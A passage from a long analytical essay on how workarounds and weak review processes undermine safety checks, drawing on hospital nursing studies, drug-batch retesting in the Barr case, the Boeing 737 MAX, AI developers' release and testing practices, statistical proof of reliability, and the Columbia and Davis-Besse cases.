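Many nurses believe that some workarounds protect patients. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) reports on 91 shifts of observation in two Australian hospitals, along with interviews and focus groups. Hospital policy required nurses to take a computer on a trolley to the bedside and check each drug against the patient's chart. When a patient had a drug-resistant infection, nurses often left the trolley at the door to avoid carrying the infection to the next room. They knew this made a medication error more likely, and some had a colleague stand at the door and read out the chart.

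Sometimes nurses could follow the rule only by withholding treatment, as when a drug order had expired and no doctor was available to renew it. Policy also required two nurses at the bedside for certain drugs. One nurse said that patients would die waiting if staff followed this rule for every intravenous drug. This was presumably an exaggeration, but nurses elsewhere in the hospitals said that staff on one strict ward often worked through their breaks and stayed late. Debono and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a second check at the bedside adds little safety unless the two nurses check independently.

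A systematic literature search gives some support to the nurses' view. In *Do healthcare professionals work around safety standards, and should we be worried?*, Clark, Lawton and colleagues (2024) screened about 10,000 records and kept 27 papers on workarounds to 21 kinds of safety standard. All but two reported organisational causes such as workload, lack of training or conflicting rules. Six described the effects on patients as more good than bad, and four described harmful effects.

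That is weak evidence that workarounds are good for patients. The papers mostly report what staff thought the effects were, and staff who have just broken a rule have a reason to believe that doing so helped. Clark and colleagues also accepted only papers that took the "safety II" view associated with Hollnagel, which treats adaptation as a normal source of safety. This excluded papers that regarded every departure from the rules as a violation. *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) reviewed a different set of studies and concluded that workarounds that look beneficial at first frequently endanger patients.

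In *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?*, Tucker, Zheng, Gardner and colleagues (2020) compared how often nursing units used workarounds with the rate at which patients developed pressure injuries (wounds caused by lying in one position for too long). They found a significant relationship only when they took into account how often things such as supplies and equipment failed. On units with few such failures, more workarounds were associated with more pressure injuries.

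A plausible explanation is that nurses on a badly supplied unit work around things that are broken, while nurses on a well-supplied unit are more often skipping a process that works. The study compares units and does not establish that the workarounds caused the wounds. Still, this explanation fits the nurses' own accounts better than the view that workarounds are always harmful or always harmless.

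### How to tell a useful workaround from a dangerous one

Whether a workaround is harmful depends partly on the purpose of the obstacle it bypasses. A flat battery has no safety purpose, so working around it does no harm as long as the nurse still checks the drug and the patient. Other obstacles are deliberate safeguards, and the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory warns that bypassing one can create an immediate hazard.

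Concentrated potassium can stop the heart if it enters the blood too quickly, so hospitals restrict how doctors may give it. In a Japanese study that Clark and colleagues reviewed, 73 percent of physicians had moved the drug from prefilled syringes into empty ones to get around a restriction when they thought a patient's care required it. Some may have been right. But a mistake with this drug can kill before anyone can correct it, so a hospital whose patients need exceptions should provide an official way to make them.

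How harmful a workaround is also depends on whether something else does the job of the skipped step. The colleague who reads out the chart from the doorway preserves most of the check, a nurse who memorises the chart in the corridor preserves less, and one who scans a barcode on the doorjamb preserves none.

The hardest thing to judge about a workaround is who else relies on the step it changes. A nurse who gives a drug early but signs for it at the scheduled time knows that the patient has had it. A second nurse who checks the chart in between doesn't know this and could give the drug again. Nurses in the Australian hospitals dealt with this by telling one another, but that stops working when someone goes on a break. The person using a workaround often can't see this kind of risk, for the same reason the helicopter crews couldn't, so good intentions and experience are not enough.

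Debono and colleagues propose that hospitals sort their policies in advance into green, orange and red. Staff could work around a green policy when it helps the patient, would need guidance from a senior colleague for an orange one, and could never work around a red one. A tired nurse on a night shift would then not have to decide which rules matter most. They did not test the idea, and the sorting would be difficult, since a policy that seems safe to work around on one ward may be the only check left after another ward has dropped its own. It would at least require someone to state which rules the hospital seriously expects staff to follow.

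### What a silent fix hides

Even a workaround that is harmless in itself can do harm indirectly, because it removes the evidence that something needs repair. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses for a total of 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 failures, or about six or seven in an eight-hour shift. Of these, 28 were errors and 166 were problems such as missing supplies, broken equipment or incomplete information.

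In 93 percent of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and took no further action. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, including several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit was now short of linen, and nobody told whoever was responsible for supplying it.

The researchers counted even telling a manager or the department responsible as doing more than this, but nurses did so only 7 percent of the time. One nurse who did had received a sleeping child on a specialised intensive care bed that should have stayed in its own unit. She returned the bed, then rang that unit's manager to explain the mistake so that the manager could prevent another. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

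Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes a shift to failures like these. Tucker and Edmondson estimate that this would cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in nursing time. The lost time also leaves nurses less time to report the causes, so the same failures recur. Most of the nurses interviewed felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle by themselves, and 70 percent believed that their manager expected them to. The sample is small, and a third of the observation took place in one hospital, but the pattern was similar at all nine hospitals.

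Keeping records does not solve this if people enter only enough to get past the screen. For 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides that Koppel and colleagues could classify, the reason entered was in effect that the barcode would not scan. Nobody could tell from those entries whether to replace the scanners, reprint the labels or retrain the staff. In one of the Australian hospitals, a warning next to the patient's name showed everybody on the ward when a drug was overdue, and nurses took it as a sign of personal failure. Some marked the drug as "delayed" to make the warning disappear. Managers would then have seen fewer late drugs and had less reason to add staff.

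Tucker and Edmondson argue that hospitals should value the "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the supply department about it. But a nurse who complains about an unworkable rule may also have to admit to breaking it. In the Australian study, a temporary nurse described being put in charge of the keys against hospital policy when the ward was short of permanent staff. The nurse said that managers knowingly ignored this, but that if anything went wrong, "I am hung out to dry".

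## How can a system pass review without meeting the purpose of the criteria?

When a nurse scans a barcode taped to a doorjamb, the computer records a check that nobody made. A company can similarly complete every form for a product without answering the question the review was meant to settle. Unlike the nurse, its managers often control the test, the wording, the criterion or the timetable, so they may not have to break any rules. Some of the practices described below are legitimate in the right circumstances, and people still disagree about whether they were legitimate in several of these cases.

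### Repeating the test

Before an American drug company sells a batch of tablets, it must test samples against a written specification, for example that they contain 90 to 110 percent of the labelled amount of the drug. Suppose a test gives 89 percent. The batch may be too weak, or the analyst may have made a mistake. The obvious way to find out is to test again, but retesting can also allow the company to release a bad batch.

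Suppose a bad batch has a 20 percent chance of passing each test. The chance that it fails five independent tests in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so it has about a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five tries. For *n* tries, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Tests | Chance that the bad batch passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
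| 10 | 89% |

If the company stops testing at the first passing result and discards the failing ones, its records for this batch look the same as its records for a good batch.

The leading court case on this is *United States v. Barr Laboratories*. Barr made about 60 drug products, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been criticising its methods for at least four years. In the *Wolin Judgement* of February 1993, Judge Alfred Wolin found that until recently Barr had not investigated failing results and had released batches based on selective data. One of Barr's witnesses testified that the company used to throw away initial microbiology test results without evaluating them.

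By the time of the hearing, Barr had a written rule for chemical tests. If a first result failed and the laboratory could not find out why, two more analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the specification, Barr released the batch. This is much better than testing until something passes, because it raises the chance of releasing the bad batch above only from 20 percent to about 23 percent.

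Wolin rejected the two-out-of-three rule anyway. Under it, results of 89, 91 and 91 would get a batch released, although three readings that close to the limit give little reassurance. He thought the amount of retesting should depend on the history of the product and the batch rather than on a fixed rule. Barr pointed out that other firms used the same rule, and Wolin replied that industry practice has to meet the legal standard too.

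Wolin also rejected as extreme the FDA's position that a single failing result should disqualify a batch unless the company could show that the result was invalid. The arithmetic supports him, because a good batch that passes each test 95 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of failing at least one of ten tests.

Wolin declined to set a number of retests. A company could retest, but only after starting an investigation, and its procedure had to say in advance when testing would stop. He indicated that three passes out of four, or five out of six, would not be enough to overcome a failure, but that seven out of eight might be. After one failure, the bad batch would pass seven retests in a row about once in 78,000 attempts, while the good one would do so 70 percent of the time. (All of this assumes independent tests. If an analyst took the sample from an unusually strong part of a badly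 mixed batch, retesting that sample will keep giving the same misleading answer.)

The judge granted an injunction. Pink Sheet reported that a later consent order required Barr to tell the FDA about failing results on products it reintroduced, unless it could clearly document a laboratory error.

The FDA has since moved towards Wolin's view. Its nonbinding guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), condemns "testing into compliance" and tells companies to set the maximum number of retests beforehand. Unless the company finds an error in the first test, every result counts towards the release decision. The FDA also warns against averaging the original failure with the retests, since results of 80, 85 and 105 can produce an acceptable average of 90. But in one of its examples, a company might reasonably release a batch with a first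 result of 89.5 percent and seven retests all close to 99.

Nobody in this dispute defends discarding failing test results, but they disagree about how much freedom an honest laboratory needs. An article in BioPharm International calls discarding failures the most significant abuse of statistics in the field, but also argues that "peculiar judicial conclusions" and the FDA's response turned a minor quality control problem into a major one.

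### Describing the change as minor

Regulators examine new designs more closely than small changes to old ones. Limited staff makes this hard to avoid, but the difference in scrutiny gives manufacturers a reason to describe a new design as a version of an old one.

In 2011, under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to update its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The update, the 737 MAX, had larger engines mounted further forward and higher up, which changed how it handled when the nose was pitched up steeply. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data made it push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

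The most detailed account of how Boeing presented the software is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It quotes the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They planned to keep calling it MCAS within the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had. A Boeing employee authorised by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

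The description was technically accurate, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system. Boeing also told the committee that it had repeatedly identified MCAS to the FAA by name and called it new, and the committee accepts that some of the documents did. Its complaint is about emphasis and about facts that Boeing left out.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA engineers did not review MCAS in detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions. A joint panel from several countries' aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments. It concluded that FAA staff who understood the whole system would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. The panel thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower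 the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. The panel was judging what would have happened, and doing so after two crashes, but it had the technical knowledge to make that judgement.

The effect on training is easier to trace. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX with no more than 16 hours of training and no simulator time. At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds. At 11:16 that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing argued that the system operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew, and a federal jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

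Boeing also withheld a test result from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing cited the result in its own documents for years without giving it to the FAA. This was concealment in the ordinary sense of the word, but it apparently complied with the reporting rules because no specific rule required Boeing to disclose the result.

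Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the manual by saying that pilots needed to know how to fly the aircraft, not the details of each system. His argument has some merit, since a manual that covers everything is hard to use. But Indonesian investigators pointed out that a crew who had never heard of MCAS could mistake it for Speed Trim, which moves the stabiliser more slowly. The committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing had been deceptive or had shown poor judgement.

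In an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021), Boeing accepted responsibility for the conduct behind a charge of conspiring to defraud the government, and prosecutors postponed the case. In a later agreement, the department described that conduct as deceiving the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which dealt with pilot training, about MCAS. It also said that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme.

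Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 prosecutors dropped the charge in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Dozens of bereaved families tried to revive the case and lost in March 2026. In May the appeals court refused to rehear it, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

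### Changing the criterion shortly before release

The acid-pump company could also ship its leaking pump by raising the limit to 2.5 millilitres on Thursday. This would look terrible, but if the old limit was wrong, it is the right thing to do and more honest than manipulating the test.

Anthropic made a change of this kind on 14 May 2025. Its policy at the time matched levels of capability with levels of protection. The company narrowed one level of protection, the ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), which was meant to stop people stealing a model's weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 protections for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

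The change was to a footnote about insiders. According to the version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who were both very capable and working for a foreign state. The new footnote excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised, so Anthropic no longer had to be secure against a skilled employee who decided to steal the weights for private reasons.

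Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued in its changelog that theft of the weights was not a large part of the risks that required ASL-3, such as amateurs using the model to make weapons. An amateur is more likely to try to trick the public version of a model than to recruit an Anthropic engineer to steal the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that the change might be large. The new footnote counted insiders as sophisticated if they had access, or could ask for access, to systems that process the weights. Greenblatt suspected that this could cover a high fraction of the technical staff. He also doubted that the company could be well protected against organised criminals if it was not protected against its own employees, because hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. He added that somebody else might steal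 the model for commercial reasons and spread it, which would let amateurs use it without safeguards. He also objected to weakening a requirement just before the company had to meet it.

Anthropic published the revised text with the changes marked, though it did little to draw attention to them. It was also free to amend the policy.

Suspicious timing is weaker evidence when a company revises its rules often. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, starting with a complete rewrite, and at that rate almost any release will come soon after a revision. But revisions were less frequent in 2025, and this one loosened a requirement that the company was about to face for the first time. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its security on 22 May met the requirement in the old footnote. If it did, the change made no difference to the release, but if it didn't,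 Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or break its own policy without the change.

### Shortening or postponing the evidence

A company can leave a criterion unchanged but spend less time testing whether the product meets it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. A member of the testing team said that it had squeezed the work into a week, and that the testing was sufficient but this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

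GPT-4o turned out to be far from the dangerous end of OpenAI's scale, and its abilities look modest two and a half years later, so the week of testing probably reached the right answer. But the staff could not have known that when the company sent out invitations to the launch party, and it is hard to imagine them cancelling the launch on the sixth day of testing.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers of OpenAI's models now sometimes had only days, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the version it released. OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to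 the released ones.

The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published the same month makes a similar case. It explains that the company can now release better models more often and so needs tests that keep up, with occasional slower, deeper studies to check that the quick tests still work. This is reasonable, since a week of automated testing may well cover more than a month of people typing questions, but it helps less with problems that testers notice only after using a model for two months. The framework sets no minimum period for testing.

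Anthropic has faced the same trade-off between testing on time and testing carefully. Its staff took three extra days over the 2024 tests to improve their methods, and the company then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. When it disclosed the delay, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model tries a task many times and the tester keeps the best attempt. It judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

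That omission reverses the arithmetic in Barr. A drug company wants its product to pass, so extra tries make a bad batch look better, whereas an AI developer testing for a dangerous ability hopes the model will fail, so too few tries make a dangerous model look safer. If a model can do something dangerous in one attempt out of five, a tester who tries once has an 80 percent chance of missing it, while an attacker who tries five times has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

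Publishing the evidence late is a separate matter, since a company may have finished its tests on time and merely been slow to write them up. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card nearly three months after the model came out. In 2025 late or missing documents became a regular complaint:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card, a short public account of the model and its tests, on 16 April. It said that the March release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing. However, it had opened the model to users with free accounts within days. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit, which Google denied.
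- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The framework that the company published the next day applies to every frontier model it plans to release, and gives examples of the term but no definition. As with MCAS, much depended on the label.
- xAI published the missing model card for Grok 4 in late August, after releasing the model in July. One of its advisers said in the meantime that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but until the card appeared nobody outside could see the results.

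Because of these delays, outsiders could not question a release decision until many people were already using the model, though none of the delays shows that a model was unsafe. A company that knows critics will read its evidence before launch also has more reason to make sure the evidence is good.

The law now addresses part of this problem. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex with the model, so the Midas Project could challenge the release within days. Under the EU's code of practice, developers also send a safety report on their most capable models to the European regulator, normally before release. Neither SB 53 nor the code specifies how long testing must take, so a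 developer could still rush its tests in a week and publish the report on time.

### Using a written exit

Release criteria sometimes include a provision for lowering them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a section on "marginal risk", the extra risk that one company's model adds to what is already in the world. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements once it has confirmed that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival and shares information to support that claim.

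The reasoning behind the clause is sound within limits, because even when a rival's model has made safeguards pointless, their filters still annoy the legitimate users they block by mistake. Anthropic's policy had a similar provision in 2025. It also committed the company to acknowledging the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to pressing the US government to regulate.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival can allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a great deal. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 attacks in 100 and the rival's stop 40, OpenAI could let its own fall to 41 and still meet the requirement. If several developers had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

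The judgement is also harder than comparing labels, because two models can both be rated High although one is much more capable. Even if a weak rival model has no safeguards, loosening the safeguards on a strong model could still do harm, because an attacker would gain by switching to the strong one. The framework does not require the two models to be equally capable, but a careful assessment of overall risk would have to account for the difference.

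OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. Since using it requires a public acknowledgement, this is fairly good evidence that the company has never formally done so. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards had never applied, rather than relying on the clause.

OpenAI may never need the clause, though. Another section of the framework lists what the Safety Advisory Group should consider when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, including the "baseline risk from other deployments", which covers what competitors have released and how well they have protected it. The group can therefore find weaker safeguards sufficient because a competitor's model is already available. The argument is much the same as under the clause, but in an ordinary review OpenAI doesn't have to announce it or keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

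## Who has to prove what, and how strong must the proof be?

Barr's chemists had to decide how many passing tests outweigh a failing one, and OpenAI's advisers have to decide when safeguards are "sufficient". Both decisions are about how much doubt to accept. The reasonable amount depends on the possible gains and losses, and anyone can work it out in a simple case.

Let *B* be the gain from releasing a system that turns out to be safe, *C* the loss from releasing one that turns out to be harmful, and *p* the probability that it is harmful. The expected gain from release is

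(1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*

which is positive only if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose a safe new pump would earn the acid-pump company $1 million, while a harmful one would cost the company and its customers $99 million. With *B* = 1 and *C* = 99, the limit on *p* is 1/100, so the company should sell the pump only if it is more than 99 percent confident that the pump is safe. If a harmful pump would cost them only $9 million, the company would need to be more than 90 percent confident.

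This rule sets the standard of proof but not the burden of proof, which determines who has to pay for the evidence. Someone who already had an honest probability and knew both stakes would only have to compare them. In practice, evidence costs money, and the people best placed to produce it often want a particular answer.

The rule also treats release as a choice between now and never, although the company can often wait and learn more. Learning more can be worthwhile even when a fault is unlikely. For example, if a $1,000 inspection would prevent a $1 million accident whenever it found a fault, the company should do it even if the chance of a fault is only 1 in 500.

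### Does the law offer a ready-made standard?

Courts use graded standards of proof, which people often borrow for safety decisions. Judges generally avoid putting numbers on the two higher standards, so the percentages here are only typical suggestions. The last column gives the loss at which the *B*/(*B* + *C*) rule would require the same confidence.

| Standard | Typical use | Rough confidence | *C* if *B* = 1 |
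|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Most civil cases | Over 50% | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Some serious US civil cases, such as ending parental rights | About 75% | 3 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | 90 to 95% or more | 9 to 19 or more |
| The pump above | Release decision | 99% | 99 |

One problem with the analogy, judging from the table, is that even the strictest legal standard is too lax for a fairly ordinary industrial hazard. A criminal court can, if necessary, tolerate a few wrongful convictions in every hundred, but airline passengers would not accept a few crashes in every hundred flights.

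A verdict also concerns one past event, whereas a company makes release decisions repeatedly. If it releases 100 products and is 99 percent confident that each is harmless, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 63 percent, assuming the products are independent. A criminal court also has to convict or acquit on the evidence it has, but a company can gather more through a limited release, such as selling the product in two cities for six months.

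The reason for favouring one side also differs. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution to protect people from the power of the state. That reason doesn't apply to a pump, so anyone who wants to give a pump the benefit of the doubt needs another one, such as the harm done by going without it.

### What can a clean test record prove?

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times without a disaster. If the true disaster rate is *r*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3 percent. For *n* operations, the same calculation starts from

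(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer for small *r* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero, and recommend it for more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this "Rule of Three" very accurate when *n* is large.

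The 3 percent bound means that a surgeon with a higher disaster rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing 100 operations without a disaster. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that this surgeon's rate is below 3 percent. Someone who knows that the operation closely resembles an older, very safe one can reasonably believe the rate is far lower, but that belief is based on the older operation's record, not on the 100 new operations.

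The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of real use. Even if all 24 of the shuttle's successful flights before Challenger had flown in weather as cold as Challenger's, they would have ruled out only loss rates above about 1 in 8.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has a much more demanding target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is reasonable because a fleet flies many hours and each aircraft has many systems that must meet the target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system just meeting the target still has about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

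The 3/*n* rule requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show that a flight computer meets the target. Running continuously, one computer would need about 340,000 years and 10,000 computers would need about 34, and a single failure would invalidate the result.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a tester would wait, on average, over a million years to see one failure with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten units because these systems are so expensive.

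Engineers have several ways to try to do better than waiting:

- **Fixing faults as they appear.** Each repair makes the software more reliable, and a statistical model can project the improvement forward. But the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs take longer to find and achieve less. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs and found that discovering the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.
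- **Using several versions.** If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion. In experiments, the gain was much smaller than this. Some inputs are simply hard, and a case that defeats one team of programmers is more likely to defeat the other.
- **Trusting a good development method.** Suppose a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it. The standard formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will work the next time. That is respectable, but it leaves an 8 percent chance of missing the target.

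Combining all this evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini think it still falls far short. They show that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. An observer can be confident of a million failure-free hours after such a short test only if they were nearly that confident beforehand.

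Butler and Finelli calculate, however, that about 16 months of testing could show that a system meets the target if it receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Such testing is not feasible for flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second, but it might suit a device that acts only in rare emergencies. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

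Cheaper computing has also made very large simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that people must then doubt whether the simulator is accurate and whether correct answers are being identified reliably. Even a billion clean runs prove very little if the simulator is faulty. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what can be proved, since this depends on the system and the evidence available.

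Authorities approve airliners with computerised controls on evidence of how carefully the company wrote and checked the software, instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini summarised this approach as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting an insufficient method because nobody can prove that the software meets the requirement. Some readers called this summary a caricature. The aircraft's good safety record suggests that the method worked better than Littlewood and Strigini feared. But regulators did not have that record when they approved the first of these aircraft, and they will not have one for the next new kind of system.

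For the most dangerous systems, direct proof of safety is usually unavailable before release, and direct proof of danger may be too. The release decision then depends heavily on which side has to provide proof.

### Columbia: proving the need to look

About 80 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) later counted three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could have tried to take.

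Boeing's analysts estimated the foam's size and speed over the weekend, and both estimates were nearly right. One analyst entered them into Crater, a program that predicts damage to the tiles that protect a shuttle from the heat of re-entry. Engineers had tested Crater on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted the result, partly because the program had overestimated damage in the tests with small debris.

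On the morning of 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures. The managers she asked said they had none, and she did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers heard that they would get pictures only if they could show a "mandatory need". When CAIB asked them what that phrase meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

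Two days later the team reported that its analysis, which had large uncertainties, did not show a threat to the flight. Engineers at the briefing thought managers had instead heard that the analysis proved there was no threat. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

CAIB found that the Columbia engineers were left "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", the reverse of NASA's usual practice. Thiokol's engineers had been in the same position before Challenger, but the Columbia engineers were asking for much less, a photograph rather than a halt to a launch. Suppose there was only a 1 percent chance of serious damage, and a 1 in 10 chance of saving the crew if NASA found it. Taking the photograph would then have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving seven lives, and would have required turning the shuttle around and pausing some experiments. That seems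 an easy choice, even for someone who thought damage was unlikely.

Managers had an argument for not getting pictures of the damage. According to notes that CAIB obtained, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". If that was true, pictures would have been useless. After the accident, NASA studied whether a rescue had been possible. It concluded that by working around the clock it could have launched another shuttle, Atlantis, by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the means to clean their air. Almost everything would have had to go right, and managers would have had to be certain of the damage before 22 January, the day they cancelled the request for pictures. The chance of rescue was therefore small and shrinking, but nobody had worked out how small it was before managers decided not to get pictures.

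Managers also took more comfort from the flight record than they should have. After an earlier foam loss, the argument for continuing to fly was that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. Ham called this reasoning "lousy". By the 3/*n* rule, 112 clean flights rule out only a risk above about 1 in 37. Large pieces were known to have come off that part of the tank only six times, even counting two cases discovered later, during the investigation. Surviving six such losses is compatible with a risk of nearly 40 percent each time.

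### Davis-Besse: proving a leak without looking for it

The regulator can end up with the burden of proof too. Some weeks before workers found the Davis-Besse reactor's corroded lid in March 2002, the NRC considered ordering the reactor to shut down. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, calls the corrosion the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

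In 2001, inspectors at other nuclear plants found cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. All six other reactors built by Davis-Besse's manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. Three had cracks running around a nozzle, which could let the nozzle shoot out of the lid and cooling water escape through the hole. FirstEnergy, the company that ran Davis-Besse, had not recently inspected all of the plant's nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The plant's licence allowed no leakage of this kind.

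The NRC nevertheless decided that it could not order a shutdown for breach of the licence without direct proof of a leak. GAO calls this a Catch-22, because the only way to get the proof was to shut the plant down and inspect it.

Agency staff therefore drafted an order on a different basis: that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. In late November, Collins, the head of the NRC's reactor office, wrote a memorandum, *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*, that cited continuing inspections at similar plants. The draft order, the NRC's *Order Modifying License* (2001), would have taken effect on 31 December.

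The NRC had no guidance on how much evidence such an order needed, so staff used five safety principles from the guidance on changing a licence. In September they had concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five, and they later doubted that it met that one.

When the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order was on its way to the commissioners, the company offered a compromise. It would run the reactor 7°F cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and shut down for refuelling by 16 February instead of at the end of March. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order. One of its officials called the measures "window dressing". The agency later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

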